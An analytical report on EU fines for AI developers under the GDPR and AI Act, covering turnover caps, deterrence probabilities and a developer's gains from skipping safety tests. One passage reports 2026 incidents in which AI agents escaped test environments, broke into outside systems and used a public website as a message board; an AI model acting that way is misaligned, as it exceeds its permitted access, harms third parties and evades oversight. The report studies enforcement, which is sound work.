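The percentages in Article 83 of the GDPR apply to the turnover of an "undertaking". A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, gives this word the meaning it has in EU competition law, which is a whole economic unit, even one made up of several companies.

The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a property company that held its homes through subsidiaries, almost €14.4 million for keeping tenants' records without making sure it could delete those it no longer needed. A Berlin court closed the case, relying on German rules that tie a corporate fine to the conduct of particular individuals. The Court of Justice held that the authority did not have to attribute the breach to an identified person first, and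 that the maximum fine depends on the worldwide turnover of the whole undertaking. It reasoned that a fine can be effective, proportionate and dissuasive only if it reflects the real economic capacity of whoever has to pay it.

The *ILVA* ruling of February 2025 distinguished the maximum fine from the actual fine. ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, had kept data on former customers for too long. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, the prosecutor sought 1.5 million Danish kroner based on the parent group's turnover, but the lower court considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000. The Court of Justice agreed with the prosecutor that the maximum depends on the group's turnover. But as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"* explains, the Court treated the actual fine as a separate calculation, which depends on the facts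 of the breach. The authority or court also considers the group's resources when checking that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A higher group turnover does not by itself justify a proportionally higher fine.

It is not always obvious which companies make up one undertaking. The European Data Protection Board explains that if a parent owns all or almost all of a subsidiary, the law presumes that it controls the subsidiary's conduct on the market unless the companies prove otherwise. If the parent owns less, the authority must show that the parent could exercise decisive influence and actually did. If a technology group wholly owns an AI laboratory, the group's turnover would therefore normally count. If the group is only the biggest investor in an independent developer, the authority would have to prove control. Even full ownership can lead to litigation. In October 2024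 the Irish data protection authority used Microsoft's turnover when it fined Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn, and McCann FitzGerald report that the decision is under appeal.

### The AI Act's caps

The AI Act has two sets of fines. National authorities enforce Article 99, which mostly concerns AI systems, such as recruitment tools or chatbots. The Commission enforces Article 101, which concerns the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on.

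| Rule | Breach | Percentage of turnover | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 83 | Organisational duties | 2% | €10 million |
| GDPR, Article 83 | Basic principles, individual rights, regulators' orders | 4% | €20 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited uses of AI | 7% | €35 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Most other duties concerning AI systems | 3% | €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 99 | Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | 1% | €7.5 million |
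| AI Act, Article 101 | Any breach by a provider of a general-purpose model | 3% | €15 million |

The higher of the two figures normally applies, but under Article 99 small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, face the lower one. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments added "small mid-cap enterprises", the next size up, to the companies that the Act aims to support. These companies now also face the lower figure under Article 99.

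Article 101 contains no such exception. A start-up with €1 million of turnover could be fined at most €30,000 under the 3% tier of Article 99, but up to €15 million under Article 101 as the provider of a general-purpose model. The fixed €15 million limit suits AI development, where a company can build a powerful model before it has sold much, but it is a small sum for a start-up that has raised billions.

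For the largest developers, the percentage sets the maximum fine, and it is fairly low by EU standards. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares the 3% with the GDPR's 4% and with 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The EU can therefore fine a company a larger share of its turnover for mishandling personal data than for releasing a powerful model without assessing its risks.

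Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. This assumes that the whole group's turnover counts, but Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" and never uses the word "undertaking". If only the legal entity that provides the model counted, a group with €300 billion of turnover could put its models in a subsidiary with €1 billion, and the cap would fall from €9 billion to €30 million. The Court of Justice would probably not allow this, since Article 101 also requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and the Court relied on those words in *Deutsche Wohnen*. But the GDPR had a recital to settle the point, and a drafter who wants group turnover to count should write it into the article.

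### What the Commission must prove, and what it must consider

The Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. There are four grounds for a fine:

- The provider broke one of the Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- It did not comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
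- It did not carry out a measure that the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk.
- It did not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Skipping a safety test would come under the first ground if the model is one "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models, because providers must evaluate these models.

The 3% cap covers all four grounds. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101 has no such tier. A lower cap for obstruction would weaken deterrence, because a developer holding proof of a serious breach could cut its maximum fine by two-thirds by refusing to hand the proof over. Under the actual text, the maximum fine is the same whether the developer hides the breach or admits it. Article 101 has no equivalent of the GDPR's rule on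 linked breaches, so it is unclear whether a developer that skips a test and then lies about it faces one cap or two.

Whichever ground for a fine it relies on, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. *Deutsche Wohnen* established the same requirement for the GDPR, and the Court made it fairly easy to meet. It is enough that the company "could not be unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the GDPR. Its top managers need not have known about the conduct. The Court took both points from competition law, so it would probably apply them to Article 101 as well. In that case, a board could not protect itself by deliberately staying uninformed.

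A developer would have a better defence where the duty is vague. If the Act requires evaluations but experts disagree about which ones, a company that left out a particular test can argue that it could not have known the omission was unlawful. The code of practice for general-purpose models, a detailed set of voluntary commitments, makes this harder to argue. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Christoph, while Meta has not signed.

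When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as proportionality and appropriateness. It must also consider any commitments the provider made in a code of practice, or made to the Commission to address a systemic risk. Article 101 does not specify how much these commitments should lower the fine, or whether a provider that broke them should get any reduction. The European Data Protection Board allows a lower fine in some circumstances for following a GDPR code, and a higher one for failing to follow it if the failure is directly relevant to the breach. The Commission could sensibly do the same, because otherwise a developer might sign the code mainly to reduce future fines.

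A fined provider can appeal to the Court of Justice, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount. Besides checking for legal errors, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

### The developer's gain

The GDPR names "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided" as a possible aggravating factor, and Article 99 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, repeats the phrase. Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, does not mention financial benefit, even though these companies could gain the most from a breach.

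Article 101 of the AI Act does not list the developer's gain among the factors for setting a fine, but the legal effect of this omission is probably modest. The article does not forbid the Commission to consider the gain, and a fine that leaves the developer with a profit is hard to describe as dissuasive. There is a precedent in cartel law, where the EU regulation on fines lists only gravity and duration as factors, yet the Commission's 2006 guidelines provide for raising a fine above the illegal gain where that gain can be estimated.

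The practical effect may be greater. An authority that must consider the company's gain from an infringement has reason to demand its internal forecasts and launch plans, and to explain in its decision how it assessed them. Article 101 doesn't require the Commission to do either. If the Commission does try to count the gain, the developer can object that the legislators included this factor in Article 99 but left it out of Article 101. A drafter could prevent this dispute by adding a line that lists the factor.

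However, the fine could not exceed the cap, whatever the wording about gain. Under Article 101, a developer with €40 billion of turnover that gained €5 billion from a breach would pay no more than €1.2 billion, whereas a British judge could in principle add a gain of that size to the fine.

### Which year's turnover counts

All these percentages apply to turnover in the "preceding financial year", so the cap depends on which event that year precedes. The choice of event hardly matters for an old and stable company, but for an AI developer it can make the cap many times larger or smaller.

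Under the GDPR, the European Data Protection Board identifies the "preceding financial year" by counting back from the authority's final decision to impose the fine, not from the breach or a later court ruling. The Board takes this rule from the Court's decisions in competition cases. Article 101 of the AI Act uses the same expression without explaining it, so the same reading probably applies.

Suppose that a developer skips a required evaluation in 2027, and that its turnover grows as follows:

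| Financial year | Turnover | 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | €1 billion | €30 million |
| 2027 | €4 billion | €120 million |
| 2028 | €12 billion | €360 million |
| 2029 | €30 billion | €900 million |

The cap would be €30 million if it were based on turnover in the year before the breach, but €900 million if the Commission decides the case in 2030 and uses the year before the decision. The second reading deters much better, because managers who expect the company to grow must also expect the cap to grow. It also stops a young company from breaking the rules cheaply while its revenue is low.

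The cap still lags behind the revenue of a company growing this fast. If the Commission took its decision in December 2028, the reference year would be 2027 and the cap would be €120 million. The developer would by then have earned almost €12 billion in 2028, so the fine could not exceed about 1% of its current revenue. The Commission could triple the cap by waiting a few weeks until the new financial year had begun.

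Even when turnover grows, the cap does not track the gain closely. If the early release brought in an extra €10 billion of sales in the reference year, the cap would rise by only €300 million. If a developer's sales collapse before the decision, the cap falls too, down to the fixed €15 million. A drafter could address both the lag and the falling cap by using the highest turnover of any year from the breach to the decision, including the latest 12 months.

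### Procedural rules, but no formula

The European Commission adopted its procedural rules for these cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July 2026, and they have been in force since 10 August. A provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the evidence on confidential terms.

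The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to an overall limit of ten years. The period pauses while a case is before the Court. If the reference year is the one before the decision, a developer that drags out the investigation while its sales are growing raises the cap on its own fine.

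The AI Act contains no method for calculating the amount of a fine, and Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt only procedural rules. The European Data Protection Board's seriousness bands for GDPR fines do not bind the Commission in AI cases. The Commission's method for cartel fines starts from sales in the affected market, so it would be hard to apply to a skipped safety test, which may have no such market.

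The Digital Omnibus also introduced a daily penalty. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, direct supervision of some AI systems, including those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the Office can impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues. A company with €40 billion of turnover could pay up to about €5.5 million a day, and at that rate the total would reach €1.2 billion, the most that Article 101 allows for a company of that size, after 219 days. These payments put pressure on a company to end a continuing breach, but they do little about a test that it skipped before a release and has since carried out.

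### A developer with €40 billion of turnover

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €40 billion releases a model with systemic risk before finishing the evaluations that the Act requires. Nobody is hurt. The Commission finds out three months later, and the developer then completes the evaluations. The developer has signed the code of practice and has never been fined.

The cap is 3% of €40 billion, or €1.2 billion. One can estimate the fine by borrowing the Board's bands and applying them to this cap. The table compares two developers. One was careless but co-operated, and the other deliberately skipped the evaluations and gave the Commission misleading answers. The percentages within each band and the adjustments are assumptions.

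| Stage | Careless and co-operative | Deliberate and misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | Medium | High |
| Share of the cap | 15% | 40% |
| Starting amount | €180 million | €480 million |
| Adjustment | 20% off for prompt repair and code commitments | 25% added for misleading answers |
| Fine | €144 million | €600 million |
| Share of turnover | 0.36% | 1.5% |
| Equivalent in revenue | 1.3 days | 5.5 days |

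Either fine would be far heavier than the one a British court would probably impose. For a company with £30 billion of turnover that deliberately ignored a warning, the UK guideline produced a fine of £1.6 million to £3.9 million, or 0.005% to 0.013% of turnover. Even the careless developer here would pay a share roughly 30 to 70 times as large. The gap comes almost entirely from the starting point, which is a percentage of turnover in the EU and a fixed sum in the UK.

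The careless developer still pays only 12% of the cap, and the deliberate one pays half. Gravity and duration are the main factors in Article 101, so a fine near the full €1.2 billion would be easiest to defend for a breach that was deliberate, lasted for years and did serious harm. This breach lasted three months and injured nobody. If the Commission went close to the maximum, it would have little room to fine a worse case more heavily, and the developer could ask the Court to reduce the fine as disproportionate. The Commission could also impose much less than €144 million, because it doesn't have to use the Board's bands.

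The Commission might not impose a fine at all. Wilson Sonsini report that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses its concerns with the provider, and that it may use its formal powers if these fail. Even then, Christoph explains, a provider can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

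## Estimating how likely and how late the fine is

Becker's condition summarizes enforcement in one number, p, the probability that a company ends up paying. Six things have to happen in turn: someone outside the company notices the breach, the regulator investigates, the regulator proves the breach, it decides to impose a fine, the courts uphold the fine, and the company pays. Multiplying the six probabilities gives p, provided that each is calculated only from cases that passed the previous stage.

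| Stage | Probability at this stage | Share of breaches still in play |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the breach | 50% | 50% |
| The regulator investigates | 60% | 30% |
| The regulator proves the breach | 60% | 18% |
| The regulator imposes a fine | 70% | 12.6% |
| The courts uphold the fine | 75% | 9.5% |
| The company pays | 90% | 8.5% |

These values are invented, and none looks alarming on its own. Together they imply that more than nine in ten offenders would escape the fine, so it would have to be almost 12 times the gain to deter offending. Even if every stage worked 80% of the time, only about a quarter of offenders would pay.

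The weakest stage offers the most room for improvement. If someone noticed every breach instead of half of them, p would double to 17%, whereas perfect collection would raise it only to 9.5%.

### What delay does to a fine

A company that will not pay for years can use the money in the meantime. If it earns a return of r a year, a fine F that it pays in t years costs it F / (1 + r)^t today. When the gain arrives at once, the company complies if

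p × F / (1 + r)^t ≥ G

For a fine of €100 million, the cost today falls as follows:

| Years until payment | Cost today at a 10% return | Cost today at a 20% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | €75 million | €58 million |
| 5 | €62 million | €40 million |
| 8 | €47 million | €23 million |

If a company has an 8.5% chance of being fined, as in the first table, and would pay in five years, a €100 million fine has an expected cost today of about €5.3 million, assuming a 10% annual return.

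EU law limits the benefit of delay in two ways. First, while a developer's sales are growing, a slow investigation probably raises the AI Act's cap on the fine, and if sales grow faster than the company's rate of return, the present value of the maximum fine rises too. Second, an appeal does not suspend a Commission fine, although it does not raise the cap. In competition cases, the Commission requires companies that appeal to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, and they owe interest if they lose. If the Commission treats AI fines the same way, developers will gain little by appealing just to postpone payment.

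### What a regulator can see

Only an AI company's internal records and staff can show that it left out a safety test, whereas a factory inspector can see that a machine's guard is missing. The AI Office can read what developers publish, demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Its evaluation might reveal that the model is dangerous, but not which tests the developer ran before release or who decided to stop testing. To find that out, the Office has to know what to ask the company for.

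Detection depends heavily on developers reporting themselves. Providers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for staying silent. As of July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found such duties only in China and the EU.

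Some American states have since followed. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that all three states define these incidents narrowly and no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met the definition. Developers also do not have to report a skipped test under these rules if it leads to no incident.

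Events in 2026 give a rough idea of how much developers report. During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI reported its break-in to the AI Office, but did not report an episode in May, when its agents used RubyGems, a public software library, to reach the internet. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed its part only in September, after independent security researchers published their findings, and said the agents had been doing harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* mentions another unreported episode, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a message board.

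OpenAI reported one of these three incidents, though the law may not have required it to report the other two. One in three is still probably too high an estimate of the chance of detection, because the count leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered. All three incidents also affected outsiders, who had a chance to notice, whereas a skipped test affects nobody outside the company until something goes wrong.

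Lawyers disagree about which incidents the EU requires AI companies to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the July break-in, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta doubt that it covered even the July break-in, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

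Whistleblowers offer the best chance of discovering a skipped test, because several employees usually know about the decision. The AI Office has had an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But many of the relevant employees work in San Francisco, where that protection may be of little use. Employees who own shares would also lose money if their report delayed the company's next model.

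### Investigating and proving the breach

Once the AI Office suspects a violation, it needs staff to investigate it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office already has strong legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). A developer can put more engineers and lawyers on a single case than a regulator, which also has other developers to watch.

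Proving a breach is harder when the law doesn't list the precautions it requires. Suppose that Britain applied the "reasonably practicable" standard to AI, and a developer released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. To show that the test was reasonably practicable, a prosecutor would have to establish its cost, the size of the risk, and how far the test would have reduced that risk. In a case about an unguarded machine, the prosecutor can establish most of this from industry standards and accident records. But if the developer of a new model calls an expert who says that the test was unreliable and would have changed nothing, the prosecutor may have no recognised standard to cite.

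Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act, the employer bears this burden instead. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that the burden shifts once prosecutors prove that the employer exposed people to a material risk. The employer then has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. The rule matters most where standards are unsettled. If two equally convincing experts disagree about the value of a test, the developer wins under the ordinary criminal burden but loses under the reversed one.

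A reversed burden also gives managers a reason to record why they left out a test, since they may have to justify the decision later. But prosecutors must still learn that something is wrong and then prove that the model created a real risk, which the developer may dispute. In the first table, raising the probability of proof from 60% to 90% would raise p from 8.5% to about 12.8%.

HSE usually wins convictions in more than 90% of the cases it prosecutes. That figure is a poor estimate of the conviction rate for AI cases, because HSE selects cases it expects to win, and many of them follow an accident that has already shown the danger.

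The AI Act has no equivalent of section 40, so the burden of proof stays with the Commission. Proving a breach is easier if the developer has committed in writing to particular tests, as signatories of the code of practice do in their safety frameworks. The Commission can then compare the plan with the test records, without first establishing what a careful developer would have done. A drafter reluctant to reverse the burden of proof could get much of the benefit by making such plans compulsory and enforceable.

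### Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI

A regulator can prove its case and still lose the fine. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban within days and opened an investigation. It fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had not been open enough with users. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

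The Court of Rome annulled the fine and the campaign requirement on 18 March 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case*, 2026). The full reasons became available on 28 May and, according to the trade publication PPC Land, rest almost entirely on a procedural point. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the 2023 fault but set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. The court held that the Garante had no jurisdiction from then on (Rijo, *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*).

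The ruling did not clear OpenAI of the underlying breaches. A commentary for the Cross-Border Data Forum questioned whether the fine was proportionate but called the findings against the company "difficult to contest on the merits". Three years after the investigation began, OpenAI owes nothing unless a higher court restores the fine.

This problem should not recur under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces them. In a system with several regulators, a drafter could avoid it by keeping each case with the regulator that had jurisdiction on the date of the breach, so that a company cannot change its regulator halfway through.

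Italian regulators have 120 days to bring charges, and in October 2026 Italy's highest court held that this period starts only when the authority has completed its inquiries. NT+ Diritto's *Sanzioni privacy, il termine di 120 giorni inizia dalla piena conoscenza* reports that the inquiries can include hearing the company's side. The ruling should save some fines that companies would otherwise have challenged as too late.

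### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a face-search service, mainly to police forces. Four EU authorities have fined it under the GDPR.

| Authority | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not obeying the first decision | 2023 | €5.2 million |
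| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of it. The company said the Dutch decision was unenforceable because it had no office or customers in the EU. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, and said that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. Britain's data protection regulator also fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned that fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator had jurisdiction, so the dispute continued.

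The largest AI developers could not easily do the same. They have European subsidiaries, bank accounts and customers, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU. Clearview's example is more relevant to a small foreign laboratory that releases a powerful model for anyone to download. If the laboratory has no assets in Europe to seize, the probability that it pays may be close to zero, however high the cap on the fine is.

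### Complaints, delays and collection under the GDPR

Across the wider GDPR record, noyb calculated in January 2025 that about 1.3% of the cases before national authorities between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine. This figure is not an estimate of p, because many complaints are mistaken or trivial, and authorities settle some of the others or simply order the company to change. It also leaves out breaches that nobody complained about.

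The fines also vary enormously in size. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. In November it announced an €805 million fine on Meta in Garante Privacy's notice *Facebook*.

Large cases usually take years to reach a fine, and then the appeals begin.

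| Company and authority | Start | Fine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, France | Complaints in May 2018 | €50 million, January 2019 | Upheld in June 2020 |
| WhatsApp, Ireland | Inquiry in December 2018 | €225 million, September 2021 | Still in court in February 2026 |
| Meta, Ireland | Inquiry in August 2020 | €1.2 billion, May 2023 | Meta appealed |
| LinkedIn, Ireland | Complaint in May 2018 | €310 million, October 2024 | LinkedIn appealed |

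The French case took just over two years from complaint to final ruling. In the WhatsApp case, more than seven years after the inquiry began, the Court of Justice ruled that the company could challenge the European Data Protection Board's part in the decision, and sent the case back to a lower court.

Ireland matters most, because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. By early 2026 its Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Under Irish law, it cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and the biggest fines were under appeal. Most of the rest is therefore delayed, whereas Clearview's fines seem to have been lost. Even if a company pays the whole fine after eight years, earning 10% a year on the money in the meantime cuts the fine's present value by more than half.

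### The Commission's first AI Act inquiries

The Commission has only just started on its first AI Act cases. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reporting from Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced the requests on 14 October. They cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

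Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, found a breach or imposed a fine.

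The companies may have a defence that could end the cases early. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service, and the break-ins happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he considers it a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so it is uncertain how it applies to unreleased models.

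The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An official gave Euronews a narrower reading, saying that the Commission will not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

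The Act itself offers some support for the broader reading. Under Article 2, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which does not naturally describe an escape. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models a company uses only internally may still fall under the Act. That could matter here, since OpenAI found that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role in its break-in. A recital partly supports her argument, because it excludes internal models from the Act only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU.

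The official's version fits the text most easily, but it too has a gap. It makes the Commission's power depend on whether an unsafe test harmed someone in Europe, so two developers could take the same risk and only the one whose test caused harm there would face a fine. OpenAI could also point out that its break-in came in July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The Commission might then have to rely on failures that continued after that date.

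If the Court of Justice accepts Scannell's reading, the exemption will cover dangerous work before release and models that never leave the company. The probability of an AI Act fine for such conduct will then be zero, and raising the cap would not deter it. The exemption would not protect a developer that skips a required evaluation and then releases the model, because the model is by then on the market.

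### A quiet breach and a public one

Under the AI Act, a large developer's probability of being fined depends mainly on whether a public incident exposes the breach. The table compares judgement-based estimates for a skipped evaluation that causes no visible trouble and for one that an incident exposes after the model's release.

| Stage | Quiet breach | Breach exposed by an incident |
|---|---|---|
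| Someone notices | 15% | 90% |
| The Commission investigates | 60% | 80% |
| It proves the breach | 50% | 60% |
| It imposes a fine | 60% | 60% |
| The Court upholds the fine | 80% | 80% |
| The company pays | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **2.1%** | **19.7%** |

The 15% is lower than OpenAI's one report in three because a quiet breach has no outside victims. The 60% for imposing a fine allows for the AI Office's preference for dialogue and for cases that end in binding commitments. The last two values are higher than Italy's and Clearview's experience suggests because the Commission has sole jurisdiction over these models and a large developer has assets in Europe.

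The maximum fine for a developer with €40 billion of turnover is €1.2 billion. If the Commission always imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would be about €25 million for the quiet breach and €236 million for the exposed one. Discounted at 10% a year for payment in five years, these fall to about €15 million and €147 million. If better protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of noticing a quiet breach from 15% to 45%, its expected penalty would triple, whereas it would rise by less than a third if the Commission won every appeal and collected every fine.

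## Comparing the fine with the developer's gain

Whether an expected penalty of €15 million or €147 million deters a developer depends on how much the developer stands to gain from the breach. Until 2026, outsiders could only guess at this, because the best-known specialist AI developers were private companies. Then Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the American public, and reporters obtained OpenAI's audited accounts. The calculations below use hypothetical breaches but mostly real company figures.

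### Four parts of the gain

Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size skips required tests and releases its model four weeks early. The safety spending it avoids is the easiest part of the gain to estimate, because a regulator can demand the test plan, staff hours and computing budget, or ask an outside evaluator what the tests would have cost. If they needed 100 specialists for four weeks, at $1 million a year each, plus $22 million of computing, the developer saves about $30 million. That is less than 0.2% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, which were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

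The second part is the profit on sales made during the extra four weeks. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model raises sales by 10%, it brings in an extra $520 million over four weeks. A regulator should count only what remains after the cost of running the model. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on computing, which left about half of its revenue. At that margin, the early release earns $260 million. The 10% is a guess, and the company's launch forecasts or the rise in sales after its earlier releases would give a better figure.

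Long-term computing contracts can make a delay more expensive than this. Tully counts $630 billion of such contracts, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion. If it paid that sum evenly over ten years, it would owe about $850 million a week whether or not it had a new model to sell. Its older models would still use much of the capacity, so a delay would not waste the whole sum. But if Anthropic must pay for the computing either way, waiting saves little, and the cost of a four-week delay rises from $260 million towards the full $520 million.

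Customers who sign up during the head start may stay after it ends. To estimate this third part of the gain, an economist would look at how many customers switched supplier after earlier releases, what they spent and how long they stayed. A few large customers can dominate the estimate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's top five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Large customers may also leave quickly, since many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to Dina's (2026) account of the draft prospectus in *We must pay Google the difference*. If the early release wins $500 million a year of business and keeps it for two years, the developer gains another $500 million at the same margin.

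A developer can also earn money from customers whom a stricter one would turn away. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of the year. This gives a rough idea of what a company might earn by looking less hard for abuse, though the money is not the proceeds of a breach, since a developer can meet every legal duty and still discover abuse late.

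The fourth part is a higher valuation, if investors pay more for a company that reaches the market first. Economists usually measure such effects with an event study, which compares a share's movement around an announcement with that of the wider market. For an AI developer, other price movements would hide the effect. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on 19 November 2026, its first day of trading, and about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A gain of $1 billion, less than 0.06% of the closing value, would be undetectable among swings of that size.

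A higher valuation brings in more cash when a company sells shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, listed an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and the final price was $83. Buyers bought 1.127 billion shares in the public offering and 313 million in a private placement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so each extra dollar on the price raised about $1.4 billion. A developer about to sell shares therefore has an unusually strong reason not to delay a model.

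A share price already reflects the profits that investors expect, so adding the rise in value to the other three parts would count the same money twice. For the four-week head start, the other three come to $790 million:

| Part of the gain | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Safety spending avoided | $30 million |
| Profit on four weeks of earlier sales | $260 million |
| Profit from customers won | $500 million |
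| **Total** | **$790 million** |

The safety spending makes up 4% of the total gain and is the only part a court could establish from invoices. The whole gain is about 0.045% of Anthropic's value at the first day's close, or four cents per $97.17 share.

### Turnover and annualised revenue

Press reports often give an AI developer's revenue as a "run rate", which the company calculates by scaling its revenue for a quarter, a month or even a day up to a full year. A fine under Article 101 of the AI Act depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which can be far below the run rate if the company is growing fast.

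| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Annualised revenue | $68 billion | about $50 billion |
| 3% of 2025 turnover | $138 million | $392 million |
| 3% of annualised revenue | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |

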